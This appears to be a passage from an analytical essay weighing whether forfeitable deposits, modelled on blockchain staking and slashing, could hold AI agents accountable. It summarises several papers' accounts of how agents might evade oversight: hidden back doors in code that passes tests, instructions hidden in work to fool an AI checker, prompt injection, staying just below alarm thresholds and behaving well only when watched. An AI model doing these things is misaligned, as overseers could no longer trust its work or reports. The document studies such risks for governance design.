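Huang and colleagues tested their system for governing agents on two sets of multi-step tasks. Harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and task completion rose from 67.3% to 71.8%. But the governed agents needed approval before risky actions and could repair failed work. The results support checking actions before they happen, but provide little evidence about whether confiscating a deposit afterward would help.

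For now, then, staking networks provide most of the relevant evidence about forfeitable deposits. How far it applies to agents depends on five conditions.

### Proving that an agent did wrong

Some agent faults are nearly as easy to prove as double-signing. For example, an agent can sign a payment above its limit or promise the same exclusive item to two buyers. A program can also check whether a delivery was late or whether software passed an agreed set of tests.

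Two of the proposals try to limit agents to work that can be checked. Baxi would let agents earn money only from tasks that a machine can verify, which excludes open-ended research and much creative work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an agent keep dividing a job until it can check each part precisely. This is a sensible response to the problem of proof, but the check can miss a serious fault. The same paper warns that an agent could deliver software that passes every test of its intended functions but contains a hidden back door.

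Malice and negligence are much harder to prove. Cosmos voters and Kusama's council tried to judge operators' reasons, with unpredictable results, and an AI overseer would have to make such judgments far more often.

Suppose agents carry out 10,000 bonded tasks and misbehave in ten of them. An overseer that detects 95% of the misconduct and wrongly accuses 1% of the honest agents would seize about 110 bonds, around 100 of them from agents that had done nothing wrong. Accountable safety rules out such false accusations on Ethereum, but an agent has no similar protection from a mistaken overseer.

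False accusations also limit the size of the bond. An honest agent can afford to take a job only if its fee is at least as large as its expected loss:

fee ≥ false accusation rate × bond.

At a $5 fee and a 1% rate of false accusations, the bond can't exceed $500. This leaves out the cost of locking up the money and doing the work, so the real limit would be lower. Appeals to a panel could correct some mistakes, but they would cost money too.

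An agent can also break a rule because someone has tricked it. In a prompt injection attack, the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. The owner is then like a validator operator whose key has been stolen, since the agent's signature is real but the owner intended nothing wrong. An attacker who could reliably trick an agent could also demand a ransom for not triggering a slash, as with stolen validator keys. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for systems that filter hostile text before agents read it. A filter can fail without the owner having been negligent, so an overseer would have to judge negligence case by case.

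### An enforcer the offender can't control

A single agent is probably easier to punish than a large group of validators. Validators run the ledger on which their penalties are enforced, and a group with two-thirds of the stake can keep reports of its own offences out of it. An agent whose bond sits on an outside blockchain can't stop the smart contract from paying out once the overseer has ruled.

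The overseer is the easier target. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero) describes an agent that hides instructions in its finished work to manipulate the AI model that checks it. If the attack succeeded, the model would approve the bad work and the agent would keep its bond. Checking agents in isolated environments and screening their submissions would make this harder.

Panels, by contrast, are vulnerable to a colluding minority. TRUST selects auditors at random but gives those with more stake a better chance. Approval takes 66% of a panel's stake, so a group with slightly more than a third could block any item. Huang and colleagues reply that random selection makes it hard to target a particular case, and that sealed votes keep auditors from waiting to see how others voted. A group could still agree on its answer in advance.

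The overseers in these schemes could also become too powerful. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or a group of agents, might take control of the central systems and disable them or turn them against others. Baxi describes a similar problem for whoever sets the test thresholds. Influential companies could lobby a central authority, agents could coordinate to win a vote, and an automatic formula would give everyone a reason to game the scores it uses. Both papers leave the choice of institution open.

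A company that runs an agent marketplace could avoid some of this by enforcing penalties itself. It would know its customers, and could suspend an agent or bill its owner without requiring a deposit. Lido's operators repaid small losses before they had posted any bonds because they wanted to keep Lido's business. Deposits are most useful where no company has that kind of leverage over an agent's owner.

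### A bond as large as the harm

The April 2023 theft brought in about 350 times the validator's whole stake. AI agents create the same mismatch, because the damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, not on the size of its deposit.

Gatta and colleagues reduce the mismatch by tying the stake to the money an agent handles. This works for theft, since an agent can't steal more than it holds, but less well for other harm. An agent doing a $50 job may have access to a customer database worth far more, and payment records don't show how much data it could leak.

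Baxi's proof of "bounded economic exposure" shows a limit on the penalties an agent can owe, not on the damage it can cause. Baxi defines exposure as the sum of the penalties in an agent's current contracts. If a tier has a limit of $10,000, an agent in that tier can hold ten contracts with penalties of $1,000 each. Each contract could go wrong and cause $100,000 of damage without contradicting the theorem.

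False accusations limit how large bonds can be. For a job with a $5 fee, a $100,000 bond would be affordable only if the overseer falsely accused fewer than 1 honest agent in 20,000. Insurance can cover larger losses than a bond can, and *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that insurers charge riskier agents more and refuse those with poor controls. The premiums would give owners a reason to be careful before anything went wrong, provided insurers could tell which agents were risky. Insurers of agents would start with almost no record to learn from, whereas insurers of validators had a few hundred slashings.

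The damage may also appear after the bond has been returned. Under *Intelligent AI Delegation*, an error discovered after the dispute period would lower the agent's reputation but cost it no money. A three-week wait, like the unbonding period on Cosmos, would be far too short to catch a back door in a program, which might stay hidden for years. Holding deposits for years would raise the cost of locking up money, which weakens discipline in Gatta and colleagues' model.

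Limiting what an agent can do is often more practical than trying to set a bond that matches the harm. Baxi's tiers restrict an agent's budget as well as its penalties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* would cap the value of transactions for agents with little reputation, give each agent access only to what its task requires, and ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. The relay fix that ended the April 2023 attack similarly worked by removing the opportunity.

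### Penalizing the owner or influencing the model

A bond belongs to a person or company, even if an agent's account holds it. Slashing the bond costs the owner money but doesn't directly change the model. Proposals for slashing agents often fail to distinguish between these two effects, although the staking record provides evidence only for the effect on owners.

Slashing changed how validator software behaved only when people responded to it. Staked, for example, stopped new machines from using keys until the machines had caught up with the chain. An agent's owner can likewise respond to a penalty by narrowing the agent's permissions, requiring human approval for large payments or switching to a different model, even if the model doesn't understand what happened.

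Most owners, though, rent their models from a few developers and can't repair a fault inside one. They are like operators who installed the recommended client software and were slashed for a bug in it, while the developer lost no stake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses the related danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control takes the blame. One of its remedies for long chains of agents is a "liability firebreak", a point where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. This makes it clear who pays, but the payer may still be unable to prevent the fault. A contract that passed part of the loss to the model's developer would put more pressure on the party that could fix the fault.

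Penalizing an agent's owner also requires identifying the owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require each agent to have a verified legal owner before it enters the market. Gatta and colleagues study markets without that rule, where an owner can abandon an agent after a theft and register another. The owner may then lose only the deposit, so the deposit matters more than it would for a company that customers could sue.

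A penalty could influence the model itself in two ways. The owner could tell the agent that $1,000 depends on its conduct, which might affect what the model chooses to do. Or a developer could train the model on records of past tasks to make it less likely to repeat actions that led to a slash.

Deterrence would depend on whether a loss that falls on someone else changes the model's behavior. Arguments for deterrence usually leave this question out because they assume that the agent maximizes its own profit. Baxi, for example, proves that "rational" agents will invest in passing the tests. Rationality in this sense is a reasonable assumption about a company that sells an agent's services, but a less obvious one about the model. Researchers could test whether a bond deters the model by giving it the same tasks with and without one and counting the violations.

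Training on slashing records carries a different risk, because it would discourage whatever the overseer detected. That could include honest work the overseer had misjudged as well as careless or harmful actions. Training could also reward a model for hiding its violations. *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that advanced agents will keep their activity just below any fixed alarm level, and recommends that overseers use hidden measures that change over time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which models recognized that they were being tested and adjusted their behavior. A model that can tell when it is being watched could avoid penalties by behaving well only then.

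### Copies that fail together

Many agents may be copies of one model, just as many validators run the same client software. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If their failures are independent, about one agent fails each month, and an insurance pool that can cover five failures will almost always be large enough. If a shared flaw causes all the failures, all 1,000 agents fail at once about every 83 years on average, which empties the pool.

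*Distributional AGI Safety* notes that copies of one model may cooperate more easily because they are less likely to have conflicting aims. But it says that its layers of protection work only if they tend to fail for different reasons. An overseer built on the same model as the agent could miss exactly the mistakes the agent makes. The later *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists dependence on a few models as a threat to the whole system.

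Shared flaws weaken panels in the same way. A majority of five AI auditors, each with a 5% error rate, will be wrong about once in 860 items if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if they all make the same mistakes. When penalties depend on agreement, a single auditor built differently could lose money for correctly disagreeing with the others.

The proposals rely mainly on variety among evaluators to limit shared errors. Huang and colleagues suggest using auditors from different model families and adjusting the calculations for shared errors. Baxi would require at least three judges with different designs and would replace judges that agreed too closely. In Baxi's earlier work, a panel of three models from different developers reached agreement scores of about 0.69 to 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement. Those scores are below the proposed ceiling of 0.95, but agreement can come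 from shared knowledge or shared mistakes, and only items with known answers can be used to tell which.

Judges from different developers may still make the same mistake, as three separately written clients did on Holesky. Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they could easily repeat the same errors from it.

A market could also copy Ethereum's correlation penalty and take a larger share of each bond when many agents fail at once. Owners would then have a reason to avoid the most popular model. This might not be enough, since Ethereum operators moved away from Geth after public pressure, without any change in the penalties. Agent owners would also have a stronger reason than those operators to stay with the most popular option. Ethereum's clients all do the same job, so an operator gives up little by choosing a rare one, but a less popular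 model may do worse work every day, and the failure it protects against might never happen.
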